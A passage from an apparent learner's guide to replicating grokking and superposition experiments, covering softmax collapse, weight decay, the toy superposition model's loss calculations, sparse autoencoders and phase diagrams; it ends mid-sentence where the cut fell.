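The useful term has phase 2φ, so output weights of the form cos(wc + ψ) favour the right answer, c = a + b, when ψ = 2φ. A frequency's strength grows at a rate governed by the cosine of the mismatch 2φ − ψ, and its phase turns at a rate governed by the sine. All the frequencies in a neuron grow at the same time, and each grows faster as it gets stronger. The frequency that starts out strong and well aligned comes to dominate the neuron.

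He and colleagues proved this for networks without attention, with a squaring activation and small starting weights. Their experiments on addition modulo 23, mostly using the complete table with no test set, also produced single-frequency neurons with ReLU. A learner could test the prediction by recording each neuron's strengths and mismatches before training and comparing them with the frequency that eventually dominates. The theory doesn't yet explain why a transformer ends up using five of 56 frequencies, because a transformer's neurons share an embedding and can't develop independently.

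Wang and colleagues reached a similar result in October 2026 without assuming that waves were relevant. They derived the frequencies from statistics of the training questions. Their analysis also explains why networks with tanh generalized poorly in their experiments, while those with ReLU or squaring did well. Growth depends on the part of the activation function that behaves like x², which tanh lacks near zero. In a small check modulo 7, about half of 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and a simplified version of the equations correctly predicted it for 93% of those neurons.

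### Rounding errors and loss spikes

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and grokking experiments train models for long enough that this matters. In the usual 32-bit format (float32), adding a number much smaller than 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1.

Suppose the right answer's logit is ahead of all the others combined by a margin m. The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In 32-bit precision (float32), when m passes about 16.6, e⁻ᵐ is too small to change the 1, so the computed loss and the gradient for the right answer's logit both become exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues named this softmax collapse. The standard recipe comes close to it, with a final test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a margin of about 15. Some losses in the ablations were below 10⁻⁷, and a learner who wants to measure losses that low should compute them in 64-bit precision (float64).

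Once a network gets every training answer right, multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 lowers the loss without changing any answer. For example, if the right logit leads a single rival by 2, the loss is 0.127, and doubling both logits reduces it to 0.018. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorization the gradient points largely in the direction that scales the logits, most strongly in the last layers. The gap between the right logit and its rivals therefore keeps growing until rounding stops the learning.

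In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak and colleagues described networks whose training loss stayed near zero for long stretches and then spiked, with test accuracy jumping at the same time. They suggested that these "slingshots" might help cause grokking when there is no weight decay. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed that slingshots are unnecessary when a network has weight decay or another regularizer, since many of their one-layer networks grokked without any spikes. They speculated that, without weight decay, the spikes act as a regularizer and favour the general solution. They could also cause spikes by lowering the precision of the loss.

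Two papers in 2026 traced the spikes to rounding. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that they disappear in float64, even if only the logits and the loss use it. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, describe the sequence of events:

1. The margins of all the training questions pass 16.6, and the gradients almost vanish.
2. Adam's running average of the squared gradients shrinks towards zero.
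3. Weight decay, or the small gradients that remain on the wrong answers, pulls a few margins back below 16.6, and their gradients return abruptly.
4. Adam divides these gradients by the square root of its tiny average and takes a huge step, which shows up as a spike in the loss.

They rewrote the loss so that it never adds e⁻ᵐ to 1 directly, and the spikes stopped. This table gives average test accuracy for one-layer transformers on addition modulo 31, trained on half of the table with λ = 1:

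| Precision of the logits | Margin at which rounding starts | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 5.5 | 93.3% | 100% |
| float32 | 16.6 | 94.3% | 100% |
| float64 | 36.7 | 100% | 100% |

Adam's ε, a small constant added to the number it divides by, is also involved. As the margin m grows, gradients shrink in proportion to e⁻ᵐ, but Adam's steps stay close to full size until the gradients are about as small as ε. Weight decay then balances the steps, and the margin settles near ln(1/ε). With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, that is 18.4, just beyond the float32 limit, so the network hits the limit before the margin settles. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the margin settles at about 16.1, and Barron and colleagues saw no spikes with the ordinary loss when ε was 10⁻⁷ or larger.

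For a replication, the easiest fix is to convert the logits to float64 before computing the loss, as Nanda and colleagues did. This adds little computation because the rest of the network can stay in float32. A learner who prefers the corrected loss is better off with the current version of the code. An earlier version could produce invalid gradients, apparently because an AI agent had oversimplified the code for publication.

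Slingshots can still seem to help, and Barron and colleagues argue that their effect depends on what else limits the weights. In a network with LayerNorm before its output and no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights, which makes later steps relatively smaller and so acts like a cut in the learning rate. With neither LayerNorm nor weight decay, a spike only does damage. On one task, a² + b² modulo 97, it lowered test accuracy from 61% to 23%, whereas networks with the corrected loss went on to reach 85%.

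### Is weight decay necessary?

Early explanations of grokking focused on weight decay. In *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023), Varma and colleagues argued that a network contains a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, and that the generalizing one is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits from smaller weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it gradually shifts the network towards the efficient circuit. This fits the standard experiment well, including the cleanup phase, when the memorized part disappears. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, the argument concerns networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, so it can't show that other networks need weight decay to grok.

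Some networks clearly grok without weight decay. One example is Kumar and colleagues' network trained on arithmetic modulo 23. They note that their result agrees with earlier work by Gromov, who studied similar networks with one hidden layer. Prieto and colleagues explain why the loss matters here. Squared error gives every output a fixed target, so the network can't keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits. They also found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings.

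*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* tested whether training with cross-entropy needs weight decay itself or only something to keep the logits small. It replaced the exponential in softmax with StableMax, a function that grows much more slowly (x + 1 for positive logits, 1/(1 − x) for negative ones). Networks trained on 40% of the table at p = 113, which had stayed at chance level on the rest, now grokked without decay, even as their weights grew. Another experiment removed the part of each gradient that pointed along the existing weights. This stopped the network from merely scaling up its weights, and the network generalized with no initial period of overfitting. Grokking therefore doesn't require decay or smaller weights, though with the ordinary loss something has to stop the logits from growing without limit.

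In October 2026, Wang and colleagues gave decay a different role, as a threshold that decides which neurons survive. In their equations, a frequency has three strengths in each neuron: one in the weights for a, one in the weights for b and one in the output weights. Each grows in proportion to the product of the other two and shrinks in proportion to λ. In the simplest case, where all three equal x and their phases match, the rate of growth is

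dx/dt = Cx² − λx

where C depends on the data and the learning task. This is positive only if x is greater than λ/C. Frequencies that start above the threshold grow faster and faster, and the rest die away.

They tested decay on addition modulo 113 with 80% of the table as training data, after replacing a tenth of the training answers with random ones. Using Adam, they got four different outcomes:

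- **λ = 0:** the network memorized everything, including the wrong answers, and scored 0% on the test set.
- **λ = 0.0001:** it still memorized the wrong answers but scored almost 100% on the test set.
- **λ = 0.0005:** it generalized and ignored the wrong answers.
- **λ = 0.001:** training failed to converge.

Weight decay was clearly needed here, but this doesn't refute Prieto and colleagues, because the network used the ordinary softmax and could fit the random answers only by memorizing them. The threshold comes from an approximation for small weights, which the researchers don't claim holds throughout training.

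The results conflict much less once the setups are side by side:

| Experiment without weight decay | Loss | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, one-layer transformer | cross-entropy | 30%, modulo 113 | memorizes only |
| Kumar and colleagues, one hidden layer | squared error | 90%, modulo 23 | groks |
| Prieto and colleagues, two hidden layers | cross-entropy | 40%, modulo 113 | memorizes only |
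| Prieto and colleagues, two hidden layers | cross-entropy with StableMax | 40%, modulo 113 | groks |
| Wang and colleagues, one hidden layer | cross-entropy | 80%, modulo 113, a tenth of answers random | memorizes only |

The amount of training data also affects whether networks generalize without weight decay. When Prieto and colleagues trained networks without decay on more of the table, the networks began to generalize, then stopped when softmax collapse set in. They stopped later in float64 than in float32. The famous run by Power and colleagues, which also generalized without decay, trained on half of its table, compared with 30% in the standard recipe.

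## The superposition model: its definition, a worked case and how to check it

Unlike the modular-addition network, the smallest superposition model is simple enough to work out on paper.

### What counts as superposition

A layer with two dimensions produces two numbers, which mark a point on a plane. If each feature has its own direction on that plane, two features can sit at right angles, and a later layer can read either one without error from the other. A third feature has to overlap with at least one of them. When the third feature is present, it looks like a small positive or negative amount of the feature it overlaps with, an error called interference. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, which causes interference.

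Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, suggest superposition but don't prove it, because superposition is only one of their causes. Suppose two features point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in a layer with two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of rotation among the other causes of polysemantic neurons. Noise such as dropout is another cause, because it can push a network to store the same feature redundantly.

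Principal component analysis (PCA) also compresses many numbers into a few. It finds the m directions along which the data vary most, keeps each example's position along them and discards the rest. No purely linear method reconstructs the data better, but PCA never recovers more than m independent quantities from m dimensions. It also uses only variances and correlations. Independent features are uncorrelated whether they are present half the time or one time in a thousand, so PCA can't exploit the fact that rare features seldom occur together. Superposition relies on that fact and needs a nonlinear step to use it.

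Elhage and colleagues also give a formal test. For a matrix W whose columns are the feature directions, the representation is in superposition when WᵀW is not invertible. The test works only if W leaves out the features that the network ignores. For example, a network that stores one of two features in a single dimension has W = [1, 0], and its WᵀW is also not invertible, although the features don't overlap.

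### The model and its loss

Each input x is a list of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that it is present is q = 1 − S. The network compresses the n features to m hidden numbers, h, and reconstructs them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, the direction of feature i, is written Wᵢ. The loss is the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature and averaged over the inputs:

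L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance stands for how much a feature would help a real network with its task. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a floppy-ear detector might be among the most useful features for a network that tells dog breeds apart. Importance is set separately from sparsity because a rare feature can still matter a great deal when it is present.

The ReLU removes negative interference. Suppose feature 1 is present with value 0.8, feature 2 is absent, and their directions are exactly opposite. Before the ReLU, the output for feature 2 is −0.8. The ReLU turns this into 0, the correct value. Positive interference remains after the ReLU. If the two directions had a dot product of 0.3 instead of −1, the output for feature 2 would be 0.24.

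The bias does two different things. For a feature that the network doesn't store, the best constant guess is its average value, q/2, and a positive bias supplies it. For stored features, a negative bias can push small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it. The same bias also subtracts from the true signal, so the column has to become longer to make up for it. To return 1 when feature i is present alone with value 1, the network needs ‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ = 1, so a bias of −0.1 calls for a squared length of 1.1. (Elhage and colleagues print the relation as ‖Wᵢ‖ = 1/(1 − bᵢ). With a negative bias this would make the column shorter, and it doesn't follow from the model as they define it.)

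### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features, each present with probability q, and one hidden dimension. The network can store only one feature, or store both in opposite directions.

To store only feature 1, set W = [1, 0] and give feature 2 a bias of q/2. Feature 1 comes back exactly. The output for feature 2 is always its mean, so the loss is its variance, which is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3, and the feature is present only a fraction q of the time:

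loss from storing one = q/3 − (q/2)² = q/3 − q²/4

The model can store both features with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden number is then x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both outputs are correct when at most one feature is present. If both are present, the model outputs the difference between their values for the larger feature and 0 for the smaller one. Each output is wrong by the smaller value, so the total squared error is twice the square of that value.

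The smaller of two random values exceeds s with probability (1 − s)², which gives it a probability density of 2(1 − s). The mean of its square is

∫₀¹ s² × 2(1 − s) ds = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

Both features are present with probability q², so

loss from storing both = q² × 2 × 1/6 = q²/3

Storing both gives a lower loss when q²/3 < q/3 − q²/4. Dividing by q and collecting terms gives 7q/12 < 1/3, or q < 4/7, so the sparsity must be above 3/7, about 43%.

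| q | Sparsity | Loss from storing one | Loss from storing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 4/7 | 43% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

If the model ignores one of two features, it makes an error whenever that feature is present, which happens with probability q. If it stores both, interference causes an error only when they are present together, which happens with probability q². At 90% sparsity (q = 0.1), the average error from storing both is about one ninth of the error from ignoring one.

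The advantage disappears without the ReLU. The output for feature 1 is then x₁ − x₂ plus a bias, so its error is the full value of feature 2, apart from a constant, whether or not feature 1 is present. With the best biases, the total loss is 2(q/3 − q²/4), which is exactly twice the loss from ignoring one feature at every sparsity.

The calculation extends to features of unequal importance. Let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 an importance r of at most 1. Ignoring feature 2 now costs r(q/3 − q²/4), and storing both costs (1 + r)q²/6. Storing both is cheaper when

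q < 4r/(2 + 5r)

With r = 1 the threshold is again 4/7. It drops to 0.44 for r = 0.5 and to 0.16 for r = 0.1, so an unimportant feature has to be rare to be worth storing. If r is above 1, the network does better by ignoring feature 1, so the two features swap roles and the threshold becomes 4/(2r + 5).

These thresholds come from comparing only two fixed arrangements, but training can adjust the weights and biases freely. For example, slightly increasing the magnitude of both weights partly corrects the larger feature's reduced output when both features are present. At q = 4/7 this lowers the loss from storing both from 0.109 to 0.105, and it moves the crossing point from 0.571 to about 0.582. In a trained network, the switch should therefore occur near 4/7 but not exactly there.

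Another arrangement, W = [0.71, 0.71] with no bias, makes both outputs the average of the two features. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature model without biases exactly and found that this was the best solution when both features were common and important. Elhage and colleagues, who published his result with their paper, had not realized that it could occur with uncorrelated features. By the formulas above, averaging has a loss of q/3 − q²/4, the same as storing one feature with the right bias. Without a bias, storing one feature has a loss of q/3, so averaging is better.

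### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues open their paper with a network that compresses five features of decreasing importance into two dimensions. They trained it at three levels of sparsity. The middle columns of this table follow from the probabilities alone:

| Sparsity | Features present on average | Share of non-empty inputs with just one feature | What the network stores |
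|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | 1 | 61% | The four most important, as two opposite pairs |
| 90% | 0.5 | 80% | All five, as a pentagon |

With dense data, the network behaves much like PCA, storing the two most important features and ignoring the other three. This happens only if the features differ in importance. If all five were equally important, training on dense data would not favor any two of them, and the network could store two arbitrary mixtures of features instead, as in McGrath's averaging solution.

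At 80% sparsity, each opposite pair behaves like the one-dimensional case. The two pairs lie at right angles, so features in different pairs don't interfere.

The pentagon is harder to explain because it introduces positive interference. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so a single feature with value 1 produces a false 0.31 in the outputs for both of its neighbours. Directions two steps apart have a dot product of −0.81, and the ReLU removes this negative interference.

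Suppose that all five features are equally important and so rare that two are almost never present together. The pentagon then has a much lower loss than ignoring the fifth feature, but only if the bias is adjusted as well as the column length. Storing four features as two opposite pairs and ignoring the fifth gives a loss of about q/3, all of it from the missing feature. In a pentagon with columns of length 1 and no bias, each feature adds 2 × 0.31² ≈ 0.19 times q/3, for a total of 0.95 times q/3. Choosing the best column length reduces the total to 0.80 times q/3. Adjusting both, to a bias of about −0.27 and a squared column length of about 1.35, reduces it to roughly 0.24 times q/3.

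Most of the pentagon's advantage therefore comes from the negative bias, so leaving out the bias to simplify the code removes much of the reason for the pentagon to form. But cancelling all the interference would take a bias of −0.45 and a squared length of 1.45, and the network would then output 0 for any feature with a value below 0.31.

### Reading the plots

A model with two hidden dimensions is easy to draw, with one arrow for each column of W. The drawing's overall rotation is arbitrary because the hidden layer has no activation function, so rotating every column by the same angle leaves WᵀW, and therefore every output, unchanged. A learner's pentagon will usually be tilted differently from the published one, and the features may appear in a different order around it.

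WᵀW is better to compare, and it also works for models with too many dimensions to draw. It has one row and one column per feature. The entry in row j and column i is the amount that feature i, when present with value 1, adds to the output for feature j before the bias. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of W's columns, which are close to 1 for stored features and 0 for ignored ones, and the off-diagonal entries are interference between features.

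Elhage and colleagues show an example with 20 features, five dimensions and importances that fall by 30% from each feature to the next. With dense data, the first five diagonal entries of WᵀW are 1 and all other entries are 0. The bias is zero for each of the five stored features and equals the feature's mean for each of the rest. As the data become sparser, nonzero entries appear off the diagonal, starting with the less important features. A larger model, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, gave similar results.

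Their other plot has one bar per feature. The length of the bar is ‖Wᵢ‖, which shows whether the network stores the feature. The colour shows how much the feature overlaps with the others:

Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is column i rescaled to length 1. The sum is 0 for a feature at right angles to all others. If the sum is 1 or more, some combination of other features can activate that feature's output as strongly as the feature itself can. Both quantities are needed because the overlap can be 0 either for an ignored feature or for one with its own dimension.

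The rotation also explains why this model can't show meaningful polysemantic neurons. Its two hidden numbers are arbitrary coordinates, and rotating the picture changes which features each one responds to. Elhage and colleagues therefore built another version with a ReLU in the hidden layer, which makes individual neurons meaningful. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron stored a single feature when features were present at least half the time. When features were present 5–8% of the time, eight of them shared the five neurons. These small networks were hard to train well, so each published picture shows the best of 1,000 runs.

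### Feature dimensionality and the polytopes

When several features share a dimension, it is useful to know what fraction of it each one gets. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum now includes feature i itself. An ignored feature gets 0, and a feature with its own dimension gets 1. For a pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² ≈ 2.5, so each feature gets 1/2.5 = 2/5 of a dimension, and the five add up to the two dimensions available. Scaling every column by the same factor doesn't change the result.

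This table shows what a learner should find for feature 1 in each of the three outcomes of the five-feature run, with column lengths rounded to 1 and the features numbered in order around the pentagon:

| Arrangement | Row of WᵀW for feature 1 | Overlap | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two opposite pairs | 1, −1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1.5 | 2/5 |

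The best-known results on dimensionality come from much larger models, with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained them at many levels of sparsity and first plotted the average number of dimensions per stored feature, m/Σᵢ‖Wᵢ‖². The curve had flat stretches at 1 and 1/2, although they had expected it to be smooth. At 1/2, the network stores about 60 features in its 30 dimensions, in pairs that point in opposite directions.

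They then plotted each feature separately, and the points clustered at a few fractions that match regular shapes:

| Dimensionality | Shape | Features and dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 3 in 2 |
| 1/2 | Opposite pair | 2 in 1 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 5 in 2 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 in 3 |

Triangles and pentagons can appear in a space with 30 dimensions because the space splits into small parts at right angles to each other. Each part has its own shape, and features in different parts don't interfere. The plot supports this. Five points spread out on an ordinary sphere form a triangle around the equator with a point at each pole. If all five shared the three dimensions equally, each would get 3/5 of a dimension. The plot has no cluster at 3/5, but it does have points at 2/3, for the triangle's three points sharing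 two dimensions, and at 1/2, for the two poles sharing one.

Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimize their repulsion. If every stored feature has a column of length 1 and the biases are zero, the network's task is similar, except that it minimizes positive interference instead of repulsion. The researchers suspected that the geometry was partly specific to their toy model because it looked "too elegant to be true". In a later note, two of them reported that the shapes were usually cleaner with longer training and with more features competing for space. A learner who trains a smaller model for a short time can expect blurrier clusters.

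### What the known features make it possible to check

The learner can check the data before training anything. A share S of the entries should be zero, and the average of all entries should be q/2, where q is the probability that a feature is present. A common mistake is to enter the sparsity S where the code expects q. At 90% sparsity, this makes the data nearly dense, and the model shows no superposition.

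The loss has exact reference values too. For five equally important features at 90% sparsity, the total squared error per input is:

- 0.167 if every output is 0 (5 × q/3)
- 0.154 if every output is the feature's mean
- 0.093 if the network stores two features perfectly and outputs the mean for the other three

A run that stays at 0.167 probably has outputs stuck below zero, where the ReLU passes no gradient. The best linear network with two dimensions reaches 0.093, so a loss clearly below that shows the network is using the ReLU to store more than a linear network can. If the features have unequal importances, the learner has to multiply each feature's share of the loss by its importance. Code that averages over features instead of summing gives losses one fifth as large.

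Losses at different sparsities aren't comparable. At 90% sparsity, 59% of the inputs contain no features, and a network with no positive biases reconstructs those exactly. The loss would therefore fall as sparsity rose even if the network stored the same features in the same way.

Next, the learner can present the features one at a time and compare the outputs with WᵀW and the bias. Presenting them two at a time shows where the compression fails. If the network stores pairs of features in opposite directions, two features from the same pair cancel out when they have the same value, and both outputs are close to 0.

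Removing the ReLU is a good control. The linear network should store the m most important features at every sparsity, and if its WᵀW shows anything else, the code or the training is wrong. The interactive page *Toy Model of Superposition* trains the model in a web browser and has presets for this comparison, with 20 features in five dimensions. One preset uses a linear output on very sparse data, and the others use a ReLU on dense and on very sparse data. The page trains with AdamW at a weight decay of 0.0001, ten thousand times weaker than in the standard grokking setup.

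An unexpected shape doesn't always mean a bug, since training can settle on an arrangement that isn't the best one.

### Recovering the features with a sparse autoencoder

The usual next exercise is to recover the features from the hidden values h alone. The learner stops training the toy network, runs it on fresh inputs, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the resulting values of h. For the pentagon, the autoencoder receives two numbers per example and has to recover the five directions that produced them.

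In the simple version that Bereska and colleagues use, it computes

z = ReLU(Eh + c)

h′ = Dz

and its loss is

‖h − h′‖² + λ Σₖ |zₖ|

Each entry of z is one unit. The encoder E computes how active each unit is, and each column of the decoder D is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction. There are more units than hidden numbers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the units' activity. Bereska and colleagues use the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. If the weights are separate, the learner should hold the decoder's columns at length 1. Otherwise, training can shrink the penalty just by making the activations tiny and the columns long.

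The penalty makes the true features preferable to other combinations. In a pentagon, the point for feature 1 alone, with value 1, can also be made by adding 1.62 times each of its two neighbours, but this gives a total activity of 3.24 instead of 1. Sparse data also help. At 90% sparsity, 80% of non-empty inputs contain a single feature, so most points lie on five lines from the centre, which are easy to see in a scatter plot.

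The penalty also makes the activations too small. When one unit with a column of length 1 accounts for an input, the loss is lowest when the unit's activation is λ/2 below the true value. The learner should therefore compare directions first. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after rescaling both to length 1, which equals 1 when they match.

This comparison is misleadingly easy to pass in two dimensions. The five directions of a pentagon are 72° apart, so any direction is within 36° of one of them and has a similarity of at least 0.81 with it. A unit pointing in a random direction scores 0.94 on average. An average of 0.95 is therefore almost no evidence that training worked. The learner should require similarities very close to 1, match each true feature to a different unit, and score an untrained sparse autoencoder for comparison. Using a toy model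 with more dimensions makes the test stricter.

The right number of directions also depends on which features the toy network stored. At 80% sparsity it ignores the fifth feature, so no method could recover that feature from the hidden numbers, and the right answer is four directions. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the research company Conjecture avoided this complication by generating the data from sparse combinations of chosen directions, without a toy network. Their sparse autoencoder found features almost identical to the true ones. When they applied the method to a small language model, their first results were inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or undertrained.

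Some units may stop working during training. If a unit's input to the ReLU is negative for every example, its output is always 0 and so is its gradient, so training the encoder can't bring it back. With five units for five features, one dead unit means one missing feature. The common remedy is to resample dead units every so often:

1. Count how often each unit has been active in recent training steps, and mark those that never were.
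2. For each dead unit, pick a random example, favouring those that the sparse autoencoder reconstructs badly. A common choice makes the probability proportional to the square of the example's loss, so that an example with three times the loss is nine times as likely.
3. Point the unit's decoder column at that example's hidden numbers and rescale it to length 1. Point its encoder weights the same way, but keep them small so that the unit doesn't disrupt the others, and set its bias to 0.
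4. Clear Adam's running averages for these weights, because they belong to the old unit.

If no unit represents a feature, the examples that contain the feature have high losses, so resampling tends to place a unit near it. ARENA's exercise trains several sparse autoencoders in parallel on the five-feature model, and with resampling each eventually recovers all five features.

A learner can also try to count the features without looking at the true ones. Bereska and colleagues take each unit's share pₖ of the total activity and calculate

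F = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

which they call the number of effective features. Five equally active units give F = 5, or 2.5 features per hidden dimension. In toy models, their measure of features per dimension had a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer. It can still be wrong in a single case. If two units split one of the five features evenly between them, F rises to about 5.7 although the toy network hasn't changed.

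### Replications printed with the paper

Elhage and colleagues invited several outside researchers to comment on the work, and three of the comments in the first version report replications. These researchers wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, without using the public notebook:

- Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated all the plots of the basic results and of the two- and three-feature models, and the plot of dimensions per feature for equally important features. Sachan added that the boundaries between ignoring and storing a feature look quite different with other activation functions.
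- McGrath replicated the basic results and the two- and three-feature models before solving the two-feature case.
- Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI produced plots similar to those of the basic results and of feature dimensionality, "with very little fuss". They also saw features jump from one fraction to another during training.

Later comments on the web version describe more replications. Spencer Becker-Kahn replicated some of the key graphs with very small models. Marius Hobbhahn replicated the basic results and the whole section on networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer, and reported identical findings. Another group replicated several results before trying to train toy models without polysemantic neurons, but one of its three members had worked on the original paper.

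These replications are unusually good evidence that the published description is complete enough to rebuild the experiment and that the results don't come from a bug in one codebase. The commenters were not a random sample, since the original researchers had approached people they had already discussed the work with. The replications also use the same kind of artificial data, so they don't show whether real networks behave this way.

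*Toy Models of Superposition - Code Companion* (2024) came from a learner who followed the same route. He or she found the original paper in autumn 2023 and started by recreating a few of its plots. The following spring, the goal became to replicate every plot, and the training code went through a couple of rewrites.

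## How sparsity, importance, initialization and data change superposition

A learner can calculate by hand when superposition lowers the loss in a model with two features and one hidden dimension. They can then change the settings one at a time to see how well the calculation predicts what trained networks do, and which surprising results come from mistakes in the run.

### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues trained this smallest model over a grid of settings and recorded what happened to the second feature. They kept the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, along with the probability q that a feature is present, from 1 to 0.01. (They call this second axis sparsity, but the range only makes sense for q.) The resulting phase diagram has sharp borders between three outcomes: the network leaves out the second feature, stores it in the opposite direction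 to the first, or gives it the only dimension and leaves out the first.

To reproduce the diagram:

1. Choose about 20 values for each axis, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
2. Train ten copies of the model at each of the 400 points, with different starting weights.
3. At each point, discard the copy with the highest loss and average the other nine.
4. Plot the length of the second column, ‖W₂‖, and its overlap with the first, which together separate the three outcomes.

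This takes 4,000 networks, but each has only two weights and two biases, so a computer can train them all at once in one array.

The learner can then overlay the thresholds from the two-feature calculation on the plot: q = 4r/(2 + 5r) when r, the second feature's importance, is at most 1, and q = 4/(2r + 5) when r is larger. On a logarithmic r axis, the two curves form a symmetrical peak that reaches q = 4/7 at r = 1 and falls to q = 0.16 at both ends of the axis.

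Elhage and colleagues call the change a first-order phase change, a term from physics. The lowest achievable loss is continuous across the border, but its slope jumps. For equally important features, the slope with respect to q is about 0.05 just above q = 4/7 and 0.38 just below.

"Toy Models of Superposition" includes a second diagram for three features in two dimensions, where the first two features have importance 1 and the third's importance varies. The same loss formulas give a different diagram. If the third feature is less important than the others, it shares a dimension when q is below the same threshold as before and is not represented when q is above it. If it is more important, it always gets its own dimension. The other two then share the remaining dimension when q is below 4/7, and otherwise one of them is not represented. The border at r = 1 is therefore a vertical line.

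### A grid of larger models

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the experiment at a larger scale, with 20 hidden dimensions and equally important features. Bal tested 1, 2, 4 and 8 features per dimension at seven sparsity levels from 0 to 99%, with three seeds for each combination. Bal then classified the features by dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that each one gets. Features above 0.9 counted as dedicated, and those between 0.1 and 0.9 counted as superposed.

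When a network has one dimension per feature, each feature can have its own, so superposition should never appear. In the first sweep, however, about 8% of features looked superposed at 95% sparsity and 82% at 99%. When Bal trained those networks for 8,000 steps instead of 1,500, every feature had its own dimension. At 99% sparsity, a feature is absent from 99 out of 100 examples, so the network gets little information about it per step and learns it slowly. This control takes very little compute and is a good first step for anyone replicating the paper at high sparsity.

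For the other ratios, Bal reports these shares of dedicated features:

| Sparsity | 2 features per dimension | 4 per dimension | 8 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| 80% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row can't mean that each feature has its own dimension, because there are 160 features and only 20 dimensions. The discrepancy comes from Bal's formula, which divides ‖Wᵢ‖² by Σⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², whereas Elhage and colleagues first rescale Wᵢ in the denominator to length 1. The two versions agree only for columns of length 1. On dense data the network behaves much like PCA, and for a PCA solution Bal's version gives exactly 1 for every feature, however many there are. Elhage and colleagues' version would give an average of 20/160 = 0.125.

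High values in the table therefore probably mark where the network still behaves like a linear one. Read this way, the table shows that a network with two features per dimension leaves the linear solution at lower sparsity than one with four or eight. (The table's caption in the paper states the reverse.)

The audit's most unexpected result came with 160 features at 99% sparsity. The formula gave every feature a dimensionality of about 0.08, which would normally mean that the network had dropped them all. But Bal found that the columns had an average squared length of 1.40, so the network was storing all 160. The loss of 0.136 supports this, since a network that outputs only zeros would score about 0.53. Bal calls this a third regime, "diffuse sharing", in which each feature overlaps slightly with many others.

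The original formula gives a dimensionality of 0.08 × 1.40 ≈ 0.11, close to an equal share of 0.125. That value would have fallen in the superposed category, so the regime is less puzzling than it looked. Checking the lengths was still useful because it exposed a classification that made no sense.

Bal also trained a network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions at 95% sparsity, with each feature 10% less important than the one before. The network stored the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten completely, instead of storing all 32 badly.

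### Partial and full representation

A network can drop features even when they are all equally important. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained models of different widths (numbers of hidden dimensions) on 10,000 identical features, with an average of 50 present in each input. In narrow models, the features split into two groups, one with columns of substantial length and the other with columns close to zero. Since the features were interchangeable, which ones the network dropped must have been random. In wide models, all the columns had nearly the same length.

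They counted the stored features with

r = (Σᵢ sᵢ²)² / Σᵢ sᵢ⁴

where sᵢ is the length of column i. If 3,000 columns have the same length and the rest are zero, r is 3,000. In their models, r was always greater than the width, so even the narrow networks used superposition.

The split follows from comparing two costs. Ignoring a feature costs the same at any width. Storing it adds interference, which grows with the number of features present at once and shrinks as the width increases. Each stored feature also interferes with the others, so below some width it is cheaper to store a subset well. With n features, of which E are present on average, the critical width grows roughly as

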